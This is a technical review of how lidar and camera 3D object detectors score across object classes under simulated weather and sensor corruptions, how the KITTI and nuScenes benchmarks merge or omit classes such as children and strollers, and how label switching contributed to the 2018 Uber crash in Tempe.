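The appendix to Dong and colleagues' paper gives scores for the other two KITTI classes, pedestrians and cyclists, but only 6 of the 11 detectors detect them. Two of the six use only a camera and score so low on clean data, between 0.25 and 3.2, that their losses mean little. The table below gives average scores for the other four, SECOND, PointPillars, PointRCNN and PV-RCNN, which use only lidar. All figures are for moderate difficulty.

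| | Car | Pedestrian | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean AP | 81 | 53 | 68 |
| Loss in rain | 33 | 0 | 15 |
| Loss in snow | 33 | 1 | 15 |
| Loss in fog | 9 | 52 | 62 |
| Loss in strong sunlight | 10 | 14 | 11 |
| Loss from random noise in all points | 15 | 24 | 17 |
| Loss when the object moves fast | 29 | 49 | 44 |
| Loss when part of the object is missing | 14 | 31 | 43 |
| Loss when the object is sheared (slanted) | 39 | 15 | 8 |
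| Mean loss, all 19 lidar corruptions | 12 | 13 | 14 |

The choice of class seems to have little effect on the mean loss in points, but individual rows differ by as much as 53 points. The means differ more as shares of the clean score, with cars losing 15%, cyclists 21% and pedestrians 25%.

The choice of class changes which detector looks most robust. Of the four detectors, PointPillars has the largest mean loss on cars and the smallest on pedestrians. The gaps between detectors are only a few points, so this reversal may not hold on other data.

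Some of the pattern probably comes from size, since the same shift lowers the IoU of a small box more than that of a large one. At KITTI's IoU thresholds of 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians, a car box 3.9 m long can shift 69 cm along its length before it counts as a miss, while a pedestrian box 60 cm deep can shift only 20 cm. The fast-motion corruption shifts one third of each object's box by 20 to 60 cm and another third by half as much, which is small relative to a car but can separate the parts of a pedestrian. Shearing, however, moves points further on a larger object, so it affects cars more.

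The fog result is harder to believe. PV-RCNN's pedestrian AP of 0.67 in fog is a mean over five severities, so its AP can't have exceeded 3.4 even at the mildest. By the usual conversion, the mildest fog corresponds to a visibility of about 600 m, which should hardly affect the detection of a person 20 m away. *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used the same fog simulator on KITTI, with denser fog at the top two settings, and pedestrian scores fell by only 6.3 points. Three of the four detectors it tested on pedestrians were among the four in the table. A difference in how the two teams applied the simulator, or an error, seems more likely than a real effect of thin fog.

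Whether cars or pedestrians have the larger mean loss depends on the doubtful fog result. Without fog, the mean loss is 12.4 points for cars and 11.3 for pedestrians.

### Why simulated rain spares pedestrians

Li and colleagues built their benchmark shortly before KITTI-C. They applied 25 corruptions to KITTI's lidar data at six severity levels, including the unaltered scene, and tested eight detectors. Their main result, a mean loss of 11.01 points, covers only cars because only four of the detectors had pedestrian results.

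The appendix text gives a mean loss of 8.18 points for pedestrians, but the losses in the appendix table average 7.84. Cars lose 10.9 points on the same four detectors. Pedestrians lose fewer points than cars but a slightly larger share of their clean score, about 15% compared with 13%.

The gap between cars and pedestrians is again much larger for individual corruptions than for the means. Simulated rain lowers the pedestrian score by 2.4 points and snow by 2.6, compared with 26 and 46 for cars. Pedestrians lose more than cars when the lidar's distance measurements contain random errors. Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 4 to 12 cm lower the pedestrian score by 37 points and the car score by 10. Deleting some of the points on each object lowers the scores by 20 and 15 points, respectively. The drop in the car score therefore greatly overstates the drop for pedestrians in simulated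 rain and snow, and understates it for noise and missing points.

Li and colleagues attribute the weather result to differences in how strongly objects reflect laser light. A lidar records the strength of each returning pulse as well as the distance to the object. In the KITTI data, 59% of the points on cars have a recorded strength of zero, compared with 10% of the points on pedestrians. Droplets and snowflakes easily block weak returns, so the simulated weather removes many of the points on cars but few of those on pedestrians.

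This explanation of the scores is plausible, but they may reflect the simulator more than the rain. In Li and colleagues' test, cars lose 27.1 points both in rain of 5 mm per hour and in rain of 500 mm per hour, and they lose 26.9 in the lightest snow. The simulator seems to discard the zero-strength lidar points as soon as there is any rain or snow, which would produce the same loss every time. Dong and colleagues found a similar gap between cars and pedestrians on KITTI-C, but they used the same rain and snow simulator on the same dataset, so their result is not independent confirmation.

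Real rain seems to do much less harm. When Dong and colleagues compared sunny and rainy scenes in nuScenes, the three lidar-only detectors scored between 0.5 and 2.8 points of mAP lower in the rainy scenes. Their training data included rain, which the KITTI detectors' training data mostly lacked, and the mean over ten classes could hide a larger loss in one class. Still, the comparison gives little reason to expect a loss of 30 points on cars in an ordinary shower.

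Li and colleagues' data also show that AP can fall sharply without the detector overlooking more objects. Shearing lowers AP for cars by 40 points. The share of predicted car boxes that touch a real car but fit it too loosely rises from 10% to 24%, while the share that touch nothing stays at 46%. Many of the cars counted as missed therefore still have a box on them. A self-driving car would probably brake for a vehicle whose box was half a metre off, though it might misjudge the gap when overtaking.

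The object class that researchers score can also affect which remedy they choose. Li and colleagues tried a filter that removes stray points before detection. It raised the mean loss on cars from 11.0 to 13.6 points but lowered the loss on pedestrians slightly, from 7.8 to 7.7. When they combined the filter with extra training on altered examples, the loss was 13.4 for cars and 6.7 for pedestrians. Researchers who looked only at cars would have rejected this combination, even though it reduced the loss on pedestrians.

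### Later benchmarks and results

Results from 2025 and 2026 add little evidence by class. *Hi-ALPS* (2025) tested six lidar detectors on KITTI, and all of them did best on cars and worst on pedestrians. This confirms that pedestrians start from a lower score, but it doesn't show that any particular corruption affects them more.

*Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink et al., 2026) puts cyclists, pedestrians and motorcyclists in a "Safety Critical" group and reports it separately from cars. One kind of alteration to the nuScenes point clouds cut a detector's AP by 4% for cars and 22% for the safety-critical group, while another hardly affected either. A detector that looks robust on cars can therefore lose much more on pedestrians and riders. The alterations were deliberate attempts to mislead the detector, so the results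 are not evidence about weather or ordinary sensor faults.

In *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Han, Shen and colleagues (2026) score cars, pedestrians and cyclists on two datasets under six lidar corruptions, including rain, snow and noise. Their headline figure, a gain of 4.03 points from a new training method and a slimmer network, averages all three classes. They also pool the six corruptions, which could hide the kind of contrast that Li and colleagues found. For example, if a class lost 2 points in rain and 37 from noise, an equal mixture of the two would show a loss of about 20.

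A benchmark can also make a class look robust by not corrupting its points. *Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) simulates the weak laser returns from dark surfaces by deleting points from vehicles, bicycles and motorcycles. It deletes none from pedestrians, although people also wear dark clothes. A small drop in the pedestrian score under this corruption would therefore be no evidence that the detector copes well with dark clothing.

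Robo3D also includes test sets called KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, but with eight corruptions at three severities. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (2026) reports nuScenes-C results for a different set of eight camera and lidar corruptions, also at three severities. Comparing two "nuScenes-C" scores therefore requires checking the corruptions as well as the classes.

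### Is there a good case for reporting only cars?

Researchers have sensible reasons to report cars first. Cars are by far the most common of KITTI's three scored classes, so their AP varies less by chance. *StereoDETR* (2025) attributes the poor cyclist scores of several camera-based detectors mainly to the rarity of cyclists in the data. A single figure also makes it easy to compare a new detector with older ones. Finally, every detector in the KITTI-C study can at least detect cars.

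Small samples make small differences unreliable, but many of the differences here are large. If a test contained only 500 cyclists and the system detected 70% of them, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 4 points either way. It would be wider if many of the images showed the same people, and AP is not a simple detection rate. Even so, sampling error of that size could easily explain a 2-point gap between two detectors, but not the 43-point drop for cyclists when part of the object is missing.

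Comparison with earlier papers is a good reason to report car scores, but it doesn't justify leaving out pedestrians and cyclists. Dong and colleagues published pedestrian and cyclist scores for six detectors in 2023, so later researchers can compare results for those classes too. If a detector already recognises all three classes, scoring pedestrians and cyclists requires no extra driving, labels or corrupted data.

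The biggest practical obstacle is that some detectors recognise only cars. In Dong and colleagues' KITTI-C test, this is true of both detectors that combine lidar with a camera. On nuScenes-C, detectors that use both sensors lost a smaller share of their mAP than camera-only ones, and Dong and colleagues conclude that combining the sensors generally improves robustness. This can't be checked for pedestrians on KITTI-C, because neither lidar-camera detector has a pedestrian score. Song and colleagues built their KITTI model on one of these two detectors, Focals Conv, and the only template box they describe for it is the size of a car.

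## The nuScenes benchmark and the classes it does not score

The KITTI benchmark ranks detectors separately for each class and level of difficulty, which *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) says led researchers to compare only car scores. nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, has a single ranking for detection instead. Its main scores are averages that give every scored class equal weight, so a detector can't reach the top by recognising cars alone. However, only ten of the 23 labelled classes are scored. Strollers, wheelchairs, ambulances and debris are left out, and children count only as pedestrians.

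### How 23 labels become ten classes

Some of the 23 classes in nuScenes had only a handful of annotations. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2020) merged similar classes and removed those with fewer than 10,000 annotations.

| Labels in the data | Class in the detection score |
|---|---|
| Car, truck, trailer, construction vehicle, motorcycle, bicycle, barrier, traffic cone | One class each |
| Rigid bus, bendy bus | Bus |
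| Adult, child, construction worker, police officer | Pedestrian |
| Stroller, wheelchair, personal mobility device (such as a scooter), ambulance, police vehicle, debris, pushable or pullable object, animal, bicycle rack | None |

Missing a child lowers a detector's pedestrian score slightly, but missing a stroller has no effect on its score. Wheelchair users are not scored either, because annotators draw one box around the wheelchair and the person in it. A detector that labels a wheelchair user as a pedestrian may even lose points, since no pedestrian is annotated at that position and the scoring software can count the detection as a false alarm.

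The average also hides large differences among the ten remaining classes. Caesar and colleagues tested PointPillars, which uses lidar, and MonoDIS, which uses single camera images. Their mAPs were almost identical, at 30.5 and 30.4. But PointPillars scored 68 on cars, 60 on pedestrians and 1 on bicycles, while MonoDIS scored 48, 37 and 25.

A class score can also be misleading. When Caesar and colleagues counted only bicycles on roads and pavements, PointPillars' AP for bicycles rose from about 1 to 30. They think bicycles elsewhere tend to be parked and partly hidden. Bicycles that posed little danger may therefore account for much of the low score.

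### Scoring the rare classes

*Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (Peri, Dave and colleagues, 2022) proposed a test that scores 18 classes on the nuScenes data. The group developed the test further in *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (Ma, Peri and colleagues, 2023). The latest version of that paper includes detectors from 2026. The test scores adults, children, construction workers and police officers separately, and adds strollers, personal mobility devices, emergency vehicles, debris, and pushable or pullable objects such as shopping carts and luggage. It still has no class for wheelchairs or animals.

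The commonest of the 18 classes has 1,670 times as many labels as the rarest. Ma and colleagues therefore report three groups:

- **Common:** five classes with more than 50,000 labels each, including cars and adults.
- **Medium:** seven classes with 5,000 to 50,000, including bicycles, motorcycles and construction workers.
- **Rare:** six classes with fewer than 5,000, namely children, police officers, strollers, personal mobility devices, emergency vehicles and debris.

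They retrained existing detectors on all 18 classes and compared them with their own method, multi-modal late fusion. The table gives the mAP for each group.

| Detector | Sensors | Common | Medium | Rare | All 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | Camera | 52.3 | 31.6 | 1.4 | 27.3 |
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 76.4 | 43.1 | 3.5 | 39.2 |
| CCF | Both | 79.8 | 56.2 | 9.2 | 47.1 |
| FOMO-3D | Both | 79.9 | 59.6 | 27.6 | 54.6 |
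| Late fusion | Both | 80.7 | 64.0 | 29.2 | 57.0 |

The last three detectors score within a point of each other on common classes, but on rare classes CCF, published in 2026, scores only a third as high as the other two. A test that scored only common classes would give little reason to prefer any of them.

The two leading methods also used data from outside the driving dataset. *FOMO-3D* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) combined lidar with two large vision models, one trained on more than 10 billion image-text pairs. Ma and colleagues trained their camera detector on additional labelled images. Without these images, and before some later refinements, late fusion scored 16.9 on rare classes. That is still well above CCF's 9.2, but the additional training data explains part of the gap.

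The ten-class score does not show how well a detector performs on each class. This table compares the class results of CenterPoint with those of late fusion, which uses CenterPoint as its lidar detector.

| Class | Treatment in the ten-class score | CenterPoint AP | Late fusion AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Merged into pedestrian | 86.3 | 89.2 |
| Construction worker | Merged into pedestrian | 22.2 | 63.9 |
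| Child | Merged into pedestrian | 0.1 | 32.1 |
| Police officer | Merged into pedestrian | 1.8 | 16.1 |
| Stroller | Not scored | 4.3 | 45.4 |
| Personal mobility device | Not scored | 0.1 | 42.3 |
| Emergency vehicle | Not scored | 10.3 | 28.0 |
| Debris | Not scored | 4.3 | 11.4 |

On the standard benchmark, CenterPoint scores 87.1 for the merged pedestrian class and late fusion scores 89.9. Scoring the four kinds of pedestrian separately and weighting them equally would give means of about 28 and 50. CenterPoint's AP of 0.1 for children means that it almost never identifies them correctly as children, though it may well detect many of them as adults. Those detections count as correct in the merged score but as misses in the separate one.

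The rare classes are much harder to recognise at a distance. Within 30 m of the car, late fusion scores 37.0 on children and 43.1 on emergency vehicles. Beyond 30 m, it scores 1.5 on children and 0.2 on emergency vehicles, but still 63.9 on adults. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 30 m in about 2.2 seconds, so any behaviour that depends on recognising a child or an ambulance would begin late.

The gap between common and rare classes also appears in Argoverse 2, another driving dataset, whose benchmark scores 26 classes. The most common class has 2,500 times as many labels as the rarest. Late fusion scores 93.9 on the common group and 45.3 on the rare one. CenterPoint scores 30.2 on rare classes in Argoverse 2 and 3.5 on those in nuScenes, probably because Argoverse 2 has more examples of each rare class. The longer Argoverse 2 list includes wheelchairs and school buses and separates bicyclists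 from bicycles, but unlike the nuScenes list, it has no separate class for children.

Researchers also disagree on what counts as rare. *VERIA* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds synthetic construction vehicles, motorcycles and bicycles to nuScenes training scenes to improve detection of rare classes, but the standard benchmark already scores all three. A claim of better "long-tail" detection may therefore not cover strollers or children.

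### How late fusion joins lidar positions to camera labels

Lidar measures positions accurately but returns few points from a small object. Peri and colleagues remark that even people struggle to recognise a stroller in a lidar point cloud. A camera image shows much more detail but contains no direct measurement of distance. Late fusion runs a separate detector on each sensor's data and combines their results afterwards:

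1. CenterPoint draws 3D boxes from the lidar data, and a camera detector called Co-DINO draws flat boxes on the images. Each box has a class and a confidence.
2. The software projects every lidar box onto the image, using the known positions of the sensors. A lidar box and a camera box match if their IoU exceeds a threshold.
3. If a camera box has no matching lidar box, the software discards it. If a lidar box has no matching camera box, the software keeps it but reduces its confidence by a factor of 0.4.
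4. If matched boxes have different classes, the result takes its position and size from the lidar box and its class and confidence from the camera box.
5. If matched boxes have the same class, the software combines their two confidences.

If CenterPoint detects an adult 12 m away and Co-DINO labels the same object as a stroller, the software reports a stroller 12 m away. The reported class is correct only when the camera detector's label is correct. In one example from Ma and colleagues, the lidar detector labels a police officer as an adult and the camera detector labels the officer as a construction worker, so the software reports a construction worker.

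To combine two confidences for the same class, the software first rescales them so that 0.6 from one detector is comparable to 0.6 from the other. It then applies

p(c | camera, lidar) ∝ p(c | camera) × p(c | lidar) / p(c)

Here c is the class, and p(c) is its prior probability, before any evidence from the detectors. The formula assumes that the two detectors' evidence is independent once the class is known. Each confidence already reflects how rare the class is, so multiplying them would count its rarity twice. Dividing by p(c) corrects this. If both detectors are 60% confident and the prior is 50%, the combined confidence is 69%. If the prior is only 10%, the combined confidence is 95%, because reaching 60% from a lower prior requires much stronger evidence.

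Ma and colleagues choose the value of p(c) that gives the highest AP for each class on validation data, and they tune the rescaling in the same way. They also measure the final scores on the nuScenes validation set. If they tuned and tested on the same scenes, the scores are somewhat too high, particularly for classes with few examples. Rescaling and the formula together raised the rare-class score from 23.5 to 29.2, while late fusion leads FOMO-3D by only 1.6 points, which is too little to conclude much from.

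Where the software matches the boxes greatly affects the rare-class score. Ma and colleagues also tested converting the camera boxes into 3D boxes before matching them, using the lidar points behind each one. With the same camera detector, the score was 9.3 instead of 29.2. Background points often ended up in the converted boxes and put them in the wrong place.

Matching on the image requires an exact measurement of how the sensors are aligned. Random errors of 1° in the assumed camera angles lowered the mean over all 18 classes from 57.0 to 54.3, and errors of 4° lowered it to 51.3. Rare classes might lose the most, since they gain the most from the camera, but the published means don't show this.

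Discarding unmatched camera boxes is also risky. Ma and colleagues show heavily hidden cars that the camera detector found but the combined system missed because the lidar detector had missed them. They justify the rule by the lidar detector's high recall, meaning that it finds a large share of the real objects. Yang and colleagues object that recall is not high for small or distant objects with few lidar points. FOMO-3D therefore keeps objects that only the camera has found and estimates their distance from the image. Its lower overall score doesn't show which rule is safer, because AP doesn't account for how much more dangerous it is to miss a person in the car's path than a distant traffic cone.

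### What happens with perfect camera boxes

Ma and colleagues also replaced the camera detector's output with the true boxes and classes from the annotations. The rare-class score rose from 29.2 to 73.6, while the common-class score rose only from 80.7 to 85.9. Since the lidar detector was the same in both tests, it must have been placing boxes in roughly the right positions for most rare objects, but the system could not reliably identify which boxes contained a child, a stroller or a piece of debris.

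This suggests that recognition in the image is the main bottleneck. Results with real camera detectors also support this. When Ma and colleagues kept the lidar detector and replaced an older camera detector, YOLOv7, with Co-DINO, the rare-class score rose from 15.3 to 29.2.

However, besides correcting wrong class names, true boxes reveal objects that the camera detector missed and help suppress false alarms, because a lidar box with no true box behind it loses most of its confidence. The experiment can't separate these effects. It also doesn't show that better cameras would solve everything. Even with perfect information from the image, the rare classes remain 26 points short of a perfect score, so the lidar detector must still have missed some objects or placed their boxes badly.

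### Hierarchical AP

Ordinary AP treats every wrong class as equally wrong, so labelling an adult as a child counts as much as labelling a lamppost as a child. Peri and colleagues introduced hierarchical AP to excuse confusion between related classes. They use the nuScenes class hierarchy, which places each class in the vehicle, pedestrian or movable object superclass.

To compute hierarchical AP for children, a tester takes every box that the detector labelled "child" and applies one of three rules:

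- **Level 0:** a box on a child is correct and any other box is a false alarm. This is ordinary AP.
- **Level 1:** a box on another member of the same superclass, such as an adult, is ignored. It counts neither for nor against the detector.
- **Level 2:** a box on any labelled object is ignored unless it is on a child, so only boxes on the background are false alarms.

Suppose a scene contains two children and an adult. The detector produces two "child" boxes, the more confident one on the adult and the other on the first child. It labels the second child as an adult. At level 0, precision at the first child is 1/2 and the second child counts as zero, so AP is (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25. At level 1, the tester ignores the "child" box on the adult, so precision at the first child rises to 1 and AP rises to (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

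Hierarchical AP for children doesn't penalize labelling an adult as a child, but it still counts a child labelled as an adult as a miss, because the calculation uses only boxes labelled "child". This fits poorly with both papers' justification for the metric, which is that detecting a child as an adult is better than not detecting the child at all. Under the metric, labelling a child as an adult no longer counts as a false alarm in the adult class, but it doesn't improve the score for children.

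For late fusion, the score for children rises from 32.1 at level 0 to 44.7 at level 1 and barely changes at level 2. The score for construction workers rises from 63.9 to 73.5, and the score for strollers only from 45.4 to 48.3. Ma and colleagues conclude that detectors often find rare objects but label them as a closely related class. The figures show that late fusion often labels other people as children, but not how many real children it labels as adults and how many it misses.

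CenterPoint scores 87.1 on pedestrians as a whole but 0.1 on children at all three levels. A more useful number for safety would be the share of real children that a detector marks with a box of any pedestrian class, which some studies of camera images measure. CenterPoint's average recall for the whole pedestrian superclass is 95.5%, but that figure mostly reflects adults.

### When the wrong label matters

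Mistaking a child for an adult is harmless if the car would stop for either, or if the planning software treats all pedestrians alike. In these cases, describing a child AP of 32.1 as a failure to detect two children in three would be misleading.

Labelling a pedestrian as a child or an adult could matter when the car has to predict what that person will do next. An adult waiting at the kerb will probably let the car pass, but a small child may run out, so a careful driver slows down more for the child and leaves a wider gap. Software that makes the same distinction would benefit from a correct label, but would need it before the child moves, preferably from more than 30 m away.

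Children may be hard to tell from adults with a camera alone. Ma and colleagues point out that a small child nearby can look like a tall adult farther away. Lidar could in principle resolve this, because it measures distance and therefore height. But late fusion uses the camera's label whenever the two detectors disagree, even if the lidar detector is right. Given CenterPoint's score of 0.1 on children, using the camera's label is probably still the better rule on average.

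For some other classes, confusion within a superclass is more clearly dangerous. A police officer directing traffic can overrule a green light, which an ordinary adult can't do. A car may have to make way for an ambulance but not for a delivery van of the same size. Hierarchical AP at level 1 still ignores an "emergency vehicle" box on a van, just as it ignores a "child" box on an adult. It also ignores a "bicycle" box on a truck, because nuScenes classes both as vehicles. The seriousness of a mistake depends on how the car should respond to the object, which the hierarchy doesn't take into account when it groups objects by type.

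Peri and colleagues acknowledge that detecting the adult who pushes a stroller may be enough for safe driving, but note that a stroller can be unattended. More commonly, a parent is pushing the stroller and it enters the road first, so a car that keeps a safe distance only from the parent's bounding box could pass too close to the stroller.

The stroller score doesn't show whether a detector would avoid this error. nuScenes and the long-tail test match predicted boxes to labelled ones by the distance between their centres, not by IoU, and average AP over distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. If a detector puts its "stroller" box on the parent, centred 0.8 m behind the stroller's centre, the box can still count as correct at the 1, 2 and 4 m limits.

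### Arguments for a short list

Small samples make scores for rare classes unstable, which is one reason to keep the ten-class list. Annotators labelled each 20-second scene twice a second, so one stroller can account for 40 labels, and 1,000 stroller labels could come from as few as 25 strollers. Only some of those would be in the validation set. Late fusion scores almost as well on strollers beyond 30 m (40.5) as on nearer ones (42.0), although its scores for other rare classes, such as children and police officers, fall nearly to zero at that distance. A few easily detected strollers could produce the high score at long range.

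Ma and colleagues report that their scores change by less than 1% when they repeat the training. This shows that the training is consistent, but not that the detector would score the same on different children. Chance is still an implausible explanation for CCF's gap between 79.8 and 9.2, especially since every detector in the comparison has a gap of at least 36 points.

A second argument is that a planner may need only coarse classes. To avoid a collision, it needs an object's position, size and possible motion, and a label like "pedestrian" or "obstacle" may be specific enough. Coarse classes are also easier to learn, so Ma and colleagues trained CenterPoint to give each object three labels, such as child, pedestrian and object. This slightly improved the scores in all three groups. They ignored the two broader labels in testing, but a planner could use them when it is unclear whether a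 pedestrian is a child.

This is a good argument for merging children into pedestrians, but not for leaving out strollers and debris. The ten-class score doesn't penalise a detector for missing them, but a coarse list could if it put every solid object into some class. Adding a broad "other obstacle" class would achieve this without the need to estimate a separate AP for strollers from a few dozen examples.

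Neither side has shown how much the finer classes matter to a moving car. Peri and colleagues say they did not study the effect on motion planning or collision avoidance. Since 2020, according to Fong and colleagues, nuScenes has also included a score that compares the path a planner produces from a detector's output with the path it produces from human labels. Such a score could be used to test whether labelling a child as an adult changes the car's path, but only if the planner treats children and adults differently.

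Ma and colleagues warn that their detection scores do not fully reflect how a self-driving car performs, because safety also depends on tracking objects, forecasting their movement and planning a path. Processing speed matters too, since a car at 50 km/h covers 5 m in the 360 milliseconds that late fusion takes to process each set of sensor data on the hardware they used.

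## The 2018 Tempe crash and people who fall between pedestrian and cyclist

A wrong label can cause harm even when a system detects the object early. On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 m away. But the software never labelled her as a pedestrian, and it did not predict that she would cross in front of the car until it was too late to stop.

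The main account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Its investigators used the car's data to work out how the software had labelled Herzberg and what path it had predicted for her.

### Labels and predicted paths before the impact

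The car was traveling in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph (20 m/s). Herzberg was walking from the central median, on the car's left, across two lanes of traffic where there was no crosswalk. "Other" in the table means an unknown object. The first label came from radar and the rest from lidar.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
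| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

For the first 4.1 of the 5.6 seconds before impact, the software did not predict that Herzberg would be in the car's way. It then planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later there was no longer room. It then suppressed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do in emergencies. It sounded an alert and started a plan to slow down gradually 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

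Early accounts gave a simpler sequence of labels. Fortune's *Uber Self-Driving Car Saw Pedestrian But Still Didn’t Stop in Fatal Crash* (2018), based on the NTSB's preliminary report, lists an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle. In the final report, "vehicle" comes first and the labels switch back and forth.

### How a new label erased her movement

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, explains how the software turned a label into a predicted path:

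1. It labelled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or other.
2. It assigned the object a goal that depended on the label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally get the goal of travelling along that lane. An object labelled "other" got no goal, and the software treated it as stationary.
3. It combined the goal with the object's tracking history, meaning the positions where the sensors had already detected it, and generated possible paths.

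Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the tracking history, including the object's movement from left to right, and predicted a path from only the new label and the current position. Someone walking at 1.5 m/s covers 3.8 m in 2.5 seconds, so a prediction that they will stay put can be wrong by nearly the width of a lane on that road.

The software also mispredicted Herzberg's path while its label for her was stable. Between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before impact, the label stayed at "bicycle" and the software was building up a new history, yet it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. The goal attached to the bicycle label seems to have outweighed her sideways movement. Argo AI's guidelines recommend a separate class for cyclists, but Uber's software already had one, and here it led to the wrong forecast.

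Even if the software had labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, it might not have predicted that she would cross the road. Its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk, so it assigned no goal to pedestrians there. It could still predict such a crossing from a pedestrian's observed speed and direction, but only if it had continuously labelled the person as a pedestrian.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and added crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal. The company then simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted her path correctly and braked in time. Since the label, the history and the goals had all changed, this result does not show which change mattered most. Uber could have separated their effects by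 replaying the original sensor data with the label fixed at "pedestrian", then with it fixed at "bicycle", and then with the original changing labels but the full history.

### The other causes the NTSB found

The NTSB named the safety driver, not the labels, as the probable cause. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. Investigators concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

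The board also blamed Uber's weak safety culture. The company had no dedicated safety manager, rarely reviewed the videos of its safety drivers, and had cut the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash. The board listed Arizona's lax oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs as further factors. In its findings, it described the software's failure to classify her and predict her path as a foreseeable risk that Uber had not managed properly.

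Two of Uber's decisions about braking removed other chances to avoid the collision or make it less severe. Uber had switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with that system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfectly working sensors. Uber had also introduced the one-second delay to prevent violent braking for false alarms. After that second, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, not just to reduce the speed of impact.

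But the software would not have needed to delay braking if it had predicted the path correctly a little earlier. Uber capped automatic braking at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³. Under these limits, a car travelling at 20 m/s needs about 42 m to stop, which it would cover in 2.1 seconds at constant speed. A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would therefore have left just enough room to stop without an emergency manoeuvre, ignoring any processing delay.

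### Why a detection test could have passed this system

A tester could check ten frames per second over the 5.6 seconds before the crash and count a detection whenever the system reported any object at Herzberg's position. Uber's system tracked her until impact, so it could score 56 out of 56. This test measures whether the sensors and software detect an object.

A test that also required the label "pedestrian" would record 56 misses. But if Herzberg were one of 1,000 equally visible pedestrians, those misses would lower the average detection rate by only 0.1 percentage points. A separate score for people pushing bicycles would reveal the problem, but only if the tester had thought to create that group.

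Neither test depends on the order of the frames. Two systems could each label a person correctly in 10 of 20 frames, one by outputting "vehicle" ten times and then "pedestrian" ten times, the other by alternating between the two. Their detection rates would be identical, and their average precision could be too, since shuffling the frames doesn't change it. Uber's software, however, would have ended with ten frames of unbroken history in the first case and discarded the history at every frame in the second.

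Driving many miles did not lead Uber to fix the fault either. Its test cars had covered the route about 50,000 times, and safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. Volk and colleagues cite the crash as a reason why metrics should account for changes over time and the consistency of labels.

### Scoring labels and paths over time

Testers could have exposed the fault by staging the same kind of crossing and recording every label and predicted path. After the crash, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, showed that such staging is practical. It moved a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle in front of a standard 2017 Volvo XC90 on a closed course. The car's factory-fitted braking system avoided the dummy or greatly reduced the speed of impact.

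A tester of self-driving software would need three measurements from each crossing, one of which is the number of label changes. The NTSB's timeline lists five changes individually in 4.4 seconds, plus several more between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact. The tester should subtract label changes that match a real change, such as a cyclist getting off and starting to walk.

Another is the path error, the distance between where the software expected the person to be and where they actually were:

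e(t, h) = ‖p̂(t + h | t) − p(t + h)‖

Here p̂(t + h | t) is the position the software predicts at time t for the person h seconds later, and p(t + h) is the person's true position then. If the software predicts that someone walking at 1.5 m/s will stand still, the error is 1.5 m one second ahead and 4.5 m three seconds ahead.

Warning time is the measurement closest to safety. It is how long before the potential impact the software starts to predict, without interruption, that the person will be in the car's way. In Tempe it was at most 1.5 seconds. The car needed at least 2.1 seconds to stop before reaching the woman within Uber's braking limits, so the system would have failed on this measure.

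A test scored only on warning time would favor software that predicts everyone will walk into the road. The test therefore also needs to include people who wait on the median and cyclists who ride along the lane, and it should count how often the software brakes for them unnecessarily. Uber had introduced its braking delay to avoid this kind of false alarm.

Label changes are mainly useful for finding the cause of a bad prediction. A system that steadily calls Herzberg a bicycle may still predict the wrong path, and one that keeps the tracking history may predict the right path despite several label changes. A tester who had to choose should probably base the pass mark on warning time rather than label stability.

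### How four datasets label people on or with wheels

Testers need to know the correct label before they can count wrong ones, and datasets disagree about how to label people who are walking with a vehicle or riding something other than a bicycle. The Waymo Open Dataset, published by the self-driving company Waymo, labels boxes as vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist or sign, according to *Waymo Open Dataset*, from the documentation of the data-conversion tool py123d. Waymo states that the boxes in its camera images cover only vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists.

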